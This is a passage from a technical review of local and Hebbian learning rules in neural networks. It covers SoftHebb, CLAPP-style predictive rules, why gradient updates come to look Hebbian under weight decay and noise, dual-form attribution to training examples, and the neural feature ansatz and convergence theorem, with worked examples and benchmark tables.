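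In the example with two inputs, if there is only one hidden neuron between the inputs and the output, Oja's rule discards the label, and training the output can't recover it. With a second hidden neuron and Sanger's rule, the layer keeps both inputs, and the output layer can learn either task. Good accuracy from local features therefore doesn't contradict the theory, which rules out tuning deep weights to a task without information about it. A wide enough layer may preserve what the task needs without that tuning.

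Perin and colleagues tested a similar prediction with their automatic search for local rules. When the task was to classify one-row digits, rules that also used the layer above clearly beat rules confined to a single layer. Single-layer rules were competitive when the task was to reconstruct the same digits, where the target is the input. But rules with access to every layer did worse than rules with access only to the next one, so the difficulty of the search also affected the results.

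The discovered equations suggest how label information can reach the first layer. The first layer's classification rule has terms containing the second layer's weights and activities, and the second layer's rule uses the labels. Perin and colleagues suggest that these terms may stand in for backpropagation's backward channel. Other large terms in the first layer's loss reward strong outputs and penalise ‖Wᵀh‖², where h is the layer's output. If h is held fixed, the reward gives a Hebbian update and the penalty gives −hhᵀW, the same correction as in Oja's subspace rule.

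This learned rule was slightly less accurate than a first layer frozen to the principal components, but more accurate than one frozen to the independent components, which reached 65%. Its advantage over a frozen random first layer was larger on reconstruction, where its average loss was 1.90, compared with 3.35 for the random layer and 1.27 for backpropagation.

### SoftHebb

Koplow and colleagues found that a network trained with Oja's rule did not match gradient training on CIFAR-10. The strongest local results come from rules that add competition between neurons or a prediction task. SoftHebb, the method of Journé and colleagues, uses competition. If neuron k receives a total input uₖ, its output for learning is

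yₖ = exp(uₖ/τ) / Σₗ exp(uₗ/τ)

The sum covers all the neurons in the layer, so a strong response in one reduces the outputs of the others. A small τ approaches winner-take-all, while a larger one shares activity more evenly. The weights then change by

Δwₖ = ηyₖ(x − uₖwₖ)

This is Oja's rule with the neuron's competitive output as the leading factor. The update has the opposite sign for every neuron except the most active one, which pushes neurons towards different features.

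Each layer trains on one pass through the images, then its weights stay fixed while the next layer learns. This training uses no labels or error signal. Journé and colleagues then train a linear classifier on the last layer's output by gradient descent, for 50 to 200 passes depending on the dataset.

How well Hebbian learning works depends heavily on the network's architecture. A fully connected network with one SoftHebb layer reached 43.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.7% for backpropagation, and adding a second layer lowered SoftHebb's accuracy to 32.9%. Depth helped only in convolutional networks whose layers became much wider towards the top. Convolutional networks also reuse each filter across the image, which combines updates from many positions, and a strictly local synapse could not do this.

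With three hidden layers, SoftHebb reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10, against 84.0% for backpropagation. On STL-10, which consists mostly of unlabelled photographs, it beat supervised backpropagation by 76.2% to 74.5%, but of the two, only SoftHebb could learn from the unlabelled images. SimCLR, which also learns without labels but uses backpropagation, reached 91.5% with a much larger network. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where SoftHebb reached 27.3% and SimCLR 76.5%.

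### Local rules that predict

Self-supervised learning creates a training task from unlabelled data, and a local version gives each layer its own task. In the CLAPP rule of Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2020), in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, each layer judges whether two successive inputs come from the same image. This imitates an animal that looks at one object for a while and then shifts its gaze. Other neurons in the layer use their earlier activity to predict neuron i's current activity, and the prediction pᵢ enters the weight change:

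Δwᵢⱼ = γ pᵢ f′(zᵢ) hⱼ

The factor γ is positive while the image stays the same, negative after a change, and zero if the layer has already classified the case correctly by a sufficient margin. A second update adjusts the connections that were active at the earlier moment. The formula has the same form as backpropagation's update, but uses a prediction made within the layer instead of an error from higher layers.

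Illing and colleagues measured how much each restriction lowered accuracy on STL-10. Their end-to-end version reached 80.3%. Showing it one comparison at a time lowered this to 79.1%, while blocking gradients between layers instead lowered it to 75.0%. The fully local rule reached 73.6%, so most of the loss came from cutting communication between layers. For recognising actions in videos, blocking gradients raised accuracy from 36.1% to 41.6%, so end-to-end training on a self-supervised task does not always produce better features for a different task.

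Halvagal and Zenke's 2023 rule, latent predictive learning, makes a layer respond similarly to related views of the same image, while a Hebbian term keeps the responses from collapsing to a constant. It does not compare different images. *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?* (Wu, Delrocq and colleagues, 2026) lists its accuracy as 59.4% on CIFAR-10 and 63.2% on STL-10.

Wu and colleagues also prove that local rules of the CLAPP type can make exactly the same updates as end-to-end training. The network must be linear, its weight matrices must be square with perpendicular rows of length 1, and the prediction weights within each layer must be optimal. Such layers only rotate or reflect their input, so no information is lost and the problem is the same at every layer, but in different coordinates. The prediction weights compensate for the change of coordinates. When Wu and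 colleagues removed these conditions in simulations, the local updates became less similar to the end-to-end ones, especially in the early layers.

Guided by this theory, they developed CLAPP++, whose predictions depend on the position in the image. On CIFAR-10 it matched end-to-end training with the same loss, and on STL-10 it came within two percentage points. A version with added direct feedback from the top layer did slightly better. However, the end-to-end networks were fairly simple, and Wu and colleagues expect larger residual networks with nonlinear output stages to perform better.

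Width can also make up for a lack of communication between layers. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained convolutional networks one layer at a time on a self-supervised task. Each layer used gradients of its own loss, which passed through a small temporary network, so the method is not strictly local. Making a four-layer network 32 times wider raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14.8 points with layer-by-layer training and by 8.0 points with end-to-end training. At that width, layer-by-layer training was more accurate.

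Part of this lead came about because the end-to-end network got worse late in training. In one run it peaked at 77.4% and finished at 75.4%, while the layer-by-layer network peaked at 78.3% and stayed near that level. In very wide networks, layer-by-layer training also spread the differences between classes over more directions than end-to-end training did.

On ImageNet, training a network in separate pieces has come close to end-to-end training only when backpropagation is used within each piece. In *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2024) divided a 50-layer residual network into four blocks and trained each on its own loss. A linear classifier then reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for end-to-end training.

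### How much of the accuracy comes from learned features?

High accuracy can reflect the architecture and the classifier as well as the local rule. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu, 2026) separates these contributions more carefully than most studies. Its network extends VisNet, a model of the visual system, with fixed filters for colour and for edges at several scales. Hebbian, anti-Hebbian and local reconstruction rules train the layers above these filters, along with a memory module.

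The table compares its results with those of the other rules. In every row, the local features feed a linear classifier trained on labels by gradient descent.

| Rule | Dataset | Untrained weights | Local features | Backpropagation | Training signal for backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | MNIST | – | 99.4% | 99.5% | Labels |
| SoftHebb | CIFAR-10 | – | 80.3% | 84.0% | Labels |
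| SoftHebb | STL-10 | 68.2% | 76.2% | 74.5% | Labels |
| CLAPP | STL-10 | 21.8% | 73.6% | 81.1% | Self-supervised |
| CLAPP++ | CIFAR-10 | – | 80.5% | 80.5% | Self-supervised |
| CLAPP++ | STL-10 | – | 78.7% | 80.4% | Self-supervised |
| CLAPP++ | Tiny ImageNet | – | 36.6% | 37.6% | Self-supervised |
| VisNet | CIFAR-10 | 61.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% | Labels |
| VisNet | CIFAR-100 | 29.7% | 47.6% | 55.1% | Labels |

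On STL-10, SoftHebb's wide network reaches 68.2% accuracy with untrained weights, while CLAPP's reaches only 21.8%, so SoftHebb's slightly higher final score does not show that it is the better learning rule. In VisNet, learning adds 18.7 points on CIFAR-10, or about 27% of the accuracy above chance. The rest comes from the fixed filters, the random weights and the classifier.

Training the classifier by gradient descent doesn't make the feature learning less local, and the gradient of a single output layer is also local. The classifier also accounts for little of VisNet's result. When Fatan Serj and colleagues replaced the classifier with a method that assigns each image to the class with the most similar average features, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 80.1% to 78.3%. Labels influenced the features indirectly, because the researchers used classification accuracy to choose settings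 such as the batch size.

Removing the anti-Hebbian rule lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, more than removing any other component. Without it, neurons tend to converge on the same strong feature, a problem that Sanger's rule solves in a linear layer. Letting the classifier's gradient also change the features raised accuracy to 83.4%, so label information added a further 3.3 points in this network.

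## Why do gradient updates come to look Hebbian?

Hebbian rules don't use the target, so they often fail to pick out the inputs a task depends on. But late in training, once a network has learned its task, its gradient can point in nearly the same direction as the Hebbian update. Koplow and colleagues measured this Hebbian alignment in small networks as the cosine similarity between a layer's learning signal and its Hebbian update. In one example on CIFAR-10, a late update had an alignment of 0.93 with strong weight decay and 0.05 without it. A short calculation shows how weight decay produces the resemblance.

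### Learning has to balance decay

Koplow and colleagues put the learning rate outside both parts of the update:

ΔW = η(G − γW)

At stationarity, the average update is zero. Writing E for the average over the training data, this means

E[G] = γW

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, so the weights stay constant only if the learning signal pushes them away from zero by the same amount.

The Hebbian update zhᵀ also pushes weights outwards. To measure this, multiply each entry of the update by the matching weight and add up the results. Since z = Wh, this inner product is ‖z‖² for every example. Combining it with the stationarity condition gives

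⟨E[G], E[zhᵀ]⟩ = γ⟨W, E[zhᵀ]⟩ = γE[‖z‖²]

The result is positive unless the layer's output is always zero. The calculation doesn't require G to be a gradient, so it applies to any learning rule that reaches stationarity with nonzero weights. Koplow and colleagues show that it also holds when each neuron has its own decay rate.

In the two-weight chain from the first section, with a target of 2 and γ = 0.1, gradient descent ends with both weights at 1.38. The output is 1.9, and the remaining error of 0.1 is enough to offset the decay. The learning signal is 0.138 for each weight, and the Hebbian updates are 1.38 and 2.62. Each layer has only one weight, and its learning signal and Hebbian update have the same sign, so their alignment is 1.

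If the target is −2, the weights end at −1.38 and 1.38, and the alignment in both layers is again 1. The Hebbian update therefore points in the same direction as the gradient descent update for two opposite targets. If the target is 0, the gradient and the decay both shrink the output, and the weights go to zero.

The Hebbian and gradient updates agree only in direction. If the Hebbian rule replaced gradient descent once the chain had learned the target of 2, its updates to the two weights would be 10 and 19 times as large as the learning signal, so both weights would grow without limit. Reducing the Hebbian learning rate to a tenth would hold the first weight constant, but the second would keep growing.

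The agreement also disappears when the task changes. If the target drops from 2 to 1, only the gradient signals change sign. The alignment is −1 until the output falls below the new target and then returns to 1 as the chain approaches its new balance.

### Averages and single examples

The calculation compares the average learning signal with the average Hebbian update. Comparing the two for each example and then averaging the results requires another assumption. For gradient descent, the inner product on one example is

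⟨δhᵀ, zhᵀ⟩ = ‖h‖²(δ · z)

At stationarity, δ · z is positive on average, but examples with large presynaptic activity h contribute more to this product. Koplow and colleagues therefore assume that ‖h‖² is nearly the same for every example.

The comparison can fail without this assumption, even for a single weight. Let the inputs be 1 and 3, with targets of 1.5 and 2.9, and let γ be 0.1. The weight settles at 1. The gradient changes for the two examples are 0.5 and −0.3, and the Hebbian changes are 1 and 9. Both rules give a positive change on average, but multiplying the two changes for each example gives 0.5 and −2.7, which average −1.1.

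The assumption comes from *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, where Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) note that it holds automatically when a network normalises its activities. It also holds approximately for wide layers whose activities behave like independent Gaussian variables. With 128 such neurons of variance 1, the squared length of the activity vector averages 128, with a standard deviation of only 16.

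### How strong the alignment can be

Koplow and colleagues point out that the decay rate cancels from the cosine at exact balance. The algebra can go one step further than in their paper. Let Σ = E[hhᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the presynaptic activity, which holds the average product of every pair of activities. The average Hebbian update is then WΣ, and the alignment between the averages is

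cos = ⟨W, WΣ⟩ / (‖W‖ ‖WΣ‖)

The loss, the targets and the learning rule do not appear in this formula, so they can affect the alignment only through the weights and activities they lead to. If Σ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the presynaptic activities are uncorrelated and equally strong, the alignment is exactly 1 for every W and every rule. The table gives the alignment in some other cases for one neuron with two inputs.

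| Second moments of the two inputs | Weights | Average Hebbian update | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| 4 and 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.86 |
| 4 and 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | 0.80 |
| 100 and 1 | (1, 10) | (100, 10) | 0.20 |

The last two rows are the worst possible cases for those inputs. If the largest eigenvalue of Σ is r times the smallest, the alignment at balance cannot fall below 2√r/(1 + r). When r is close to 1, a layer must therefore look strongly Hebbian at stationarity, whatever it has learned. It may not when r is large, although the alignment is still high if the layer's weights lie mostly along the strongest input directions.

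If the decay rate cancels at exact balance, it needs another explanation why stronger decay raises the alignment in experiments. Real training only comes close to balance. Let q be the size of the remaining imbalance, ‖E[G] − γW‖, divided by the size of the decay term, γ‖W‖. If c is the alignment at exact balance and q is smaller than c, Koplow and colleagues prove that the actual alignment is at least

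(c − q) / (1 + q)

With c = 0.86 and q = 0.2, this guarantees an alignment of at least 0.55. If the decay rate falls to a quarter while the weights and the imbalance stay the same, q rises to 0.8 and the guaranteed alignment falls to 0.03. Random variation between batches has a similar effect, because it can hide a small average learning signal. This fits Koplow and colleagues' finding that larger batches give stronger alignment.

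### Measurements in small networks

Koplow and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two tasks. In the first, networks with two layers of 128 tanh neurons learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. In the second, a student network with 32 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 tanh neurons and 32 outputs learned to imitate a teacher of the same design with different random weights. The student trained on 20,000 random examples. A variant of the second task put a small two-layer transformer in front of the student network. The usual settings were a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 256 and 50 passes through the data.

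The next table gives the alignment at the end of training on the imitation task, averaged over ten random seeds. Adam is an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. The measurements come from the second layer, except those for direct feedback alignment, which come from the first. A dash means that the weights collapsed to zero.

| Network | Learning signal | γ = 0 | γ = 0.00005 | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 |
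|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student network | Gradient descent | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Student network | Adam | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.66 | – |
| Student network | Direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Student network | Random signal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | Gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Transformer | Adam | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 | – |
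| Transformer | Direct feedback alignment | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Transformer | Random signal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Alignment rises with decay in nearly every row, but by very different amounts. In the student network, direct feedback alignment already has an alignment of 0.45 without decay, which the balance argument cannot explain. In the transformer, the same method's alignment rises only from 0.08 to 0.12. Adam's result in the transformer at the weakest decay varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

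On CIFAR-10, the alignment became clearly positive while the network was still learning useful features, so the trend doesn't depend on training having finished. It also appeared with different activation functions, and in the second layer of networks with 1, 10 and 50 million parameters. Freezing some of the weights weakened the alignment, and making the network sparser strengthened it.

### A learning signal that cannot learn

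The random signal is the most informative control. It comes from a separate network that has fixed random weights, receives the same inputs as the student, and outputs four numbers. Koplow and colleagues average these numbers over the batch and use a fixed random projection to turn them into a matrix the size of the student's weight matrix. They add or subtract this matrix, whichever brings the length of the student's weights closer to 100. The signal contains no information about the targets, so the student cannot learn the task from it.

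The control uses a target length because a simpler control, which added the same random matrix at every step, would make the weights grow in that matrix's direction, and the updates would look Hebbian even without decay. With a target length and no decay, the weights reach a length of about 100. The updates then push inwards as often as outwards, so the alignment is 0.00. Decay holds the length below 100, so the updates push outwards more often and the alignment rises to 0.50.

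Two design choices make this effect easy to see. The rule contains a force that keeps the weights from vanishing, and the updates to each matrix always lie in the same few random directions. After many steps, the weights lie mostly in those directions too. If each update were instead a fresh random matrix, its alignment with the weights would be close to zero on any single step.

Neither choice weakens the conclusion, because the control only has to show that alignment can occur without learning. At the strongest decay, the student's alignment is 0.50 with the random signal and 0.59 with gradient descent, so one could not tell from these two numbers alone which network had learned the task.

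### Noise pushes the other way

Noise can turn the alignment negative. Suppose a single weight has an input of 1 and a target of 2. A weight of 2 fits perfectly, but noise moves the weight to 2.5 or 1.5 with equal probability before each update.

When the weight is 2.5, the error is −0.5, so gradient descent changes the weight by −0.5 while the Hebbian rule changes it by 2.5. When the weight is 1.5, the changes are 0.5 and 1.5. The products of the two changes are −1.25 and 0.75, which average −0.25. The average is negative because gradient descent reverses the noise, and the Hebbian update is larger when the noise has made the weight too large.

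The average of −0.25 is minus the variance of the noise, σ². With weight decay, the average product becomes

γv² − σ²

where v is the weight without the noise. Decay makes the alignment positive, noise makes it negative, and the two cancel when γ = σ²/v². Doubling the standard deviation of the noise therefore means that the decay has to be about four times as strong to keep the alignment at zero. Koplow and colleagues derive the same relation for linear regression with many inputs, where the boundary between Hebbian and anti-Hebbian alignment lies at a decay rate proportional to the noise variance.

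This is consistent with the earlier calculation. In the example with decay, the average gradient change and the average Hebbian change are both still positive. But the product of the two changes at each step can be negative on average, because noise moves them in opposite directions.

Koplow and colleagues tested the prediction by adding Gaussian noise to every parameter of the student network at each step. Across a grid of noise levels and decay rates, the points with zero alignment followed the predicted curve. Training with Adam produced a similar trend, but only within a narrower range of settings. In much larger networks and in classification, they struggled to reproduce the effect outside the last few layers.

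Ordinary training has a source of noise even when nobody adds any, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, writes out how one step changes the squared length of a layer's weights. When that length is steady on average, and ignoring very small terms, the equation becomes

⟨G, W⟩ = γ‖W‖² − ½η‖G‖²

where each term is an average over many steps. The last term comes from Pythagoras's theorem, since a step perpendicular to the weights always makes them longer. Noisy gradients make this term large. If it exceeds the decay term, the learning signal has to point inwards to keep the weights from growing. When the presynaptic activities are uncorrelated and equally strong, the average Hebbian update is a multiple of W, so an inward learning signal is also an anti-Hebbian one.

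Ziyin and colleagues describe the same three-way balance for a layer's activities, in which learning and gradient noise together offset decay. They also note that with small batches, the updates never stop fluctuating.

### Why larger networks may not fit

Koplow and colleagues say that their models were small and that larger ones often behaved differently. In the larger models, some layers, and sometimes all of them, became strongly anti-Hebbian even with high decay. They suspect these networks had not reached stationarity, but have no theory of when or why this happens.

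Normalisation is part of the explanation. Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before that step does not change the loss. The gradient then has no component along the weights, so ⟨G, W⟩ = 0. The stationarity condition E[G] = γW would make the average of this inner product γ‖W‖², which is positive for any nonzero weights, so the condition cannot hold in such a layer.

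The length of the weights can still settle where the decay and noise terms in Defazio's equation are equal. The ratio of gradient length to weight length is then √(2γ/η). For a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet with a learning rate η of 0.1 and a decay rate γ of 0.0001, the predicted ratio is 0.045. Defazio found that the normalised layers started with different ratios and all converged to about this value.

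These layers lie exactly on the boundary between outward and inward learning signals. Their Hebbian alignment averages zero if their inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, and it can have either sign if the inputs are uneven. This is compatible with Koplow and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation had a modest anti-Hebbian effect, while dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had none.

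It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Defazio reports that noise accounts for most of the size of a language model's gradients, which favours anti-Hebbian alignment. However, transformers don't apply normalisation directly after every layer of weights, so the gradient need not be exactly perpendicular to the weights.

A steady weight length is also weak evidence that a network has finished learning. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) derive the length at which the weights settle by treating the gradients as pure noise, so that the weights follow a random walk. For AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, the predicted length depends only on the learning rate, the decay rate and the number of weights. Their predictions closely matched real training runs, even though a random walk involves no task to learn.

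### Alignment early in training and in the best networks

Some Hebbian alignment appears too early for stationarity to explain. In ReLU networks training on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate, Koplow and colleagues saw alignment rise sharply soon after training began. The rise occurred in both the full update and the learning signal, and its size depended on the scale of the initial weights. It did not seem to depend on weight decay. The weights shrank throughout the rise, so weight growth cannot be the cause. Koplow and colleagues suggest that alignment rises because the network is first learning features, but they do not derive this.

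During this phase, individual neurons often stayed Hebbian or anti-Hebbian for many steps. Later, many switched back and forth between the two. By then the full update had almost no alignment on average, as it must near stationarity, because the learning signal and the decay cancel there.

*Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio, 2025) reports a longer sequence with a different family of rules, which multiply signals that reach a neuron at two different times. The layers' updates were Hebbian at first, then anti-Hebbian, then Hebbian again. The paper describes the change of sign as poorly understood.

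Strong alignment is not a sign of good learning. On the imitation task, the student networks with the lowest validation loss had little Hebbian or anti-Hebbian alignment, and the loss fell as both noise and decay became weaker. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy also came near the boundary between Hebbian and anti-Hebbian alignment.

The chain suggests one reason. Its remaining error at stationarity equals γ, so stronger decay makes the learning signal larger and easier to detect but worsens the fit. At γ = 2 or more, the weights collapse to zero. Koplow and colleagues propose monitoring alignment during training to balance decay against noise. Their results support this only as a correlation, and near-zero alignment does not guarantee success, since the random signal without decay also has near-zero alignment.

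### Training with a Hebbian rule instead

If gradient descent and Hebbian learning were doing the same thing, a network that learns by a Hebbian rule should also show the resemblance. Koplow and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with Oja's rule, and with a plain Hebbian rule that rescales the weights after every step. They tried each rule with the postsynaptic activity taken either before or after the activation function. At each step, they compared the Hebbian update with the supervised gradient for the same weights.

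The networks performed poorly. The alignment between their updates and the gradient was slightly positive or negative at first, then approached zero in every version. The published curves show single runs, though Koplow and colleagues report that other seeds gave the same result.

The cosine between two updates is the same in either order, but these experiments measure it at different weights. In a network trained by gradient descent with weight decay, the gradient update must offset the decay, so it points towards larger weights. In a network trained by Oja's rule, the Hebbian term offsets the decay instead, so the supervised gradient update need not point in the same direction as the Hebbian term.

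Hebbian alignment near stationarity is therefore a by-product of regularisation. It shows that some learning signal is offsetting the decay, but it does not identify the learning rule or the objective the network has learned. The abstract of the ICML version, listed as *Ubiquity of Homeostatic Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, applies the same reasoning to the brain. Hebbian changes at synapses do not prove that the brain learns by a Hebbian rule, although genuine Hebbian plasticity could exist alongside the emergent kind. By the same logic, these changes are not evidence that the brain uses gradient descent, since a random signal can also produce them.

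For anyone trying to understand a trained network, the stationarity condition is more useful than the alignment that follows from it. For gradient descent, it can be rearranged as

W = E[δhᵀ] / γ

so the trained weights are an average, over the training data, of error times presynaptic activity. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) starts from the same condition to derive a formula for the feature matrix. The errors δ, however, are still not local.

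## Can a trained layer's weights be read from statistics of that layer?

The stationarity condition describes a layer's weights only at the end of training. A similar formula holds throughout, because gradient descent adds one product of error and presynaptic activity to the weights for every example. If each step uses one example and t numbers the steps, the weights after n steps are

W(n) = (1 − ηγ)ⁿ W(0) + η Σₜ (1 − ηγ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ δₜhₜᵀ

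The first term is what remains of the starting weights. The second is a sum of outer products, in which weight decay has shrunk the older products more. With η and γ both at 0.1, each update shrinks by 1% at every later step, so about half of it remains after 69 steps. Once the starting weights have decayed away and the average product has stopped changing, the sum equals E[δhᵀ]/γ, which is the stationarity condition again.

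The formula is exact for plain gradient descent. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, changes the coefficients, but the result is still a sum of outer products. Adam doesn't preserve this form because it rescales the change to each weight separately.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Multiplying these weights by a new activity pattern h shows how each past example affects the layer's output. Without weight decay,

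z = W(0)h + η Σₜ (hₜ · h) δₜ

In its dual form, the layer behaves as if it stored every training activity together with its error. The output is the sum of the stored errors, each weighted by the dot product of its activity with the new one, which measures how similar they are. Suppose a neuron with two inputs starts with zero weights, and two updates add 0.4 × (1, 0) and −0.1 × (0, 1). Its weights are then (0.4, −0.1), and the input (2, 1) gives an output of 0.7. The dot products of this input with (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 2 and 1, so the dual form gives the same result, 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1.

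The dual form of the perceptron, an early single-layer network, dates from 1964. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber applied it to deep networks in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 800 neurons on MNIST and recorded all 384,000 activity patterns that entered each layer. For each test image, they added up its similarity to the training examples of each digit. The table shows how often the digit with the highest total matched the network's answer, and how often it matched the true label.

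| Layer | Network right: matches its answer | Network wrong: matches its answer | Network wrong: matches true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

The match improves in layers closer to the output, but these totals leave out the errors δₜ. In the first layer, the totals are dot products between raw images, which training cannot change, yet they still match three quarters of the correct answers. The totals therefore mainly show which images produce similar activity. When Irie and colleagues also weighted each example by the length of its error vector, they saw no consistent trend.

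The dual form is more informative about forgetting. When the network learned Fashion-MNIST after MNIST, its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. Every digit update was still in the sum, so the drop came entirely from the clothing terms added later, and removing them would restore the earlier network. The network misclassified one image of a 1 as a 3, and in the last layer that image's highest total was for class 3 of the clothing images, dresses.

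Irie and colleagues also traced a small language model. For a prompt from an article about a warship, the most similar training passages came from other articles about warships.

The method needs a record of the whole training run, and this record grows with every example. Nobody can reconstruct it from a finished model, because many different sets of outer products add up to the same matrix. Irie and colleagues add that the method shows which examples a layer combines, but not how the combination becomes a meaningful output. Any learning rule whose updates are outer products has a dual form, so the method is not specific to backpropagation. For the plain Hebbian rule, the stored values are past outputs instead of errors.

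### The neural feature ansatz

A more practical formula would need only the trained network and its data. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed one for the feature matrix WᵀW. Let u be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input h, which measures how much the output would change if each input neuron became slightly more active. Averaging its outer product over the data gives the average gradient outer product,

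Q = E[uuᵀ]

with a sum over outputs if there are several. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that

WᵀW ∝ Qˢ

for some positive power s. The original version used s = 1, and later work often uses ½. In words, a layer amplifies the input directions that affect the network's output most.

Training on a single example shows how this could happen. Suppose that only the first layer learns and that its weights start at zero. Every update is then some vector times the same hᵀ, so W = ahᵀ for some vector a, and WᵀW is a multiple of hhᵀ. By the chain rule, u is Wᵀ times another vector, so u is a multiple of h and Q is also a multiple of hhᵀ. This argument no longer works with several examples, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the ansatz only in a few special cases.

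They trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, then subtracted the starting weights before computing the feature matrices. The median correlation between the feature matrix and Q was above 0.85. For the first layers of networks that classified photographs of faces, the correlation was between 0.97 and 0.998.

The two matrices can also show what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but both matrices gave the most weight to pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered test accuracy by 3.7%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2%.

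Some of the correlation is built in, however. If v is the gradient of the output with respect to z, then u = Wᵀv, and

Q = Wᵀ E[vvᵀ] W

Any input direction that W maps to zero is therefore missing from both matrices. If E[vvᵀ] is a multiple of the identity, Q is proportional to WᵀW for every W. The main theorem of Radhakrishnan and colleagues covers such a case, a ReLU network with Gaussian inputs and very wide, random upper layers. The theorem holds for any first-layer weights, including untrained ones, so a high correlation does not show that a layer has learned its task. The same is true of Hebbian alignment.

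### A formula that must hold at convergence

Boix-Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues replaced the conjecture with a proof in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. Start from the stationarity condition, γW = E[δhᵀ], and multiply both sides on the left by Wᵀ:

WᵀW = E[(Wᵀδ)hᵀ] / γ

The vector Wᵀδ is the error that the layer passes down to its input neurons. The feature matrix is therefore the average product of that error and the input activity, divided by the decay rate. Unlike the ansatz, the theorem has no adjustable exponent. It requires weight decay and a layer that affects the output only through the product Wh.

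In the two-weight chain with a target of 2 and γ = 0.1, both weights settle at 1.38 and the hidden neuron's error is 0.138. For the first weight, the right-hand side is 1.38 × 0.138 / 0.1 = 1.9, which equals 1.38².

The same equation also holds if both weights are −1.38, which still gives an output of 1.9, or if both are 0, which always gives 0. Since the theorem is true of all three networks, it does not determine which one training will reach. If the target is −2, the weights settle at −1.38 and 1.38, and the feature matrix is again 1.9, because squaring the first layer's weight removes the minus sign, which was the only difference in what that layer learned.

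Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the theorem on five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted the data. At convergence, the theorem's two sides were highly correlated in every layer, generally more so than those of the ansatz. On CIFAR-10, the correlation stayed low for most of training and then rose sharply to almost 1, as expected of an identity that holds only at stationarity. The fit indicates how close the network is to stationarity, but it can't confirm a theory of how the features formed. The theorem does not apply to a layer whose output goes straight into normalisation, because nonzero weights there can't be stationary.

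One can measure u and δ at a single layer, but both depend on the rest of the network, so neither formula is local. Even WᵀW is unavailable at any one connection, because each of its entries is the dot product of two sending neurons' outgoing weights to the whole layer.

### Where the ansatz fails

The right power s depends on depth. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in a linear network with L layers the first layer satisfies

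W₁ᵀW₁ = Q^(1/L)

provided that the layers start out balanced, meaning that Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ = WₗWₗᵀ. With two layers, the output is W₂W₁x, so

Q = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

and taking the square root gives the ansatz. Each further layer raises the power by one. Gradient descent in very small steps preserves the balance, and weight decay creates it if it is missing at the start. Predictive coding moves weight towards the upper layers, so without weight decay it would break the relation.

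In an experiment with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between the two sides rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it. The high starting value is another sign that much of the similarity is present without any learning.

For nonlinear networks, there may be no suitable power. Tansley and colleagues give the example of max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), the sum of the positive parts of two inputs. Two ReLU neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) compute it exactly, so the feature matrix is the identity. Over inputs spread evenly around zero, Q has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere, and no power of that matrix is a multiple of the identity.

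Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 0 makes the ansatz hold exactly with s = 1. This neuron has no effect on the output, so the ansatz can fail in a network with no useless neurons and hold once one is added, even though the network still computes the same function.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues built a case in which the ansatz fails even after training with weight decay. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, only x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so they dominate Q. The network must still learn the whole function to fit the rare other inputs, and it puts most of its weight on x₃ and x₄ because the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times that of x₁x₂. After a million steps, the feature matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the theorem's prediction and less than 0.068 with the ansatz's.

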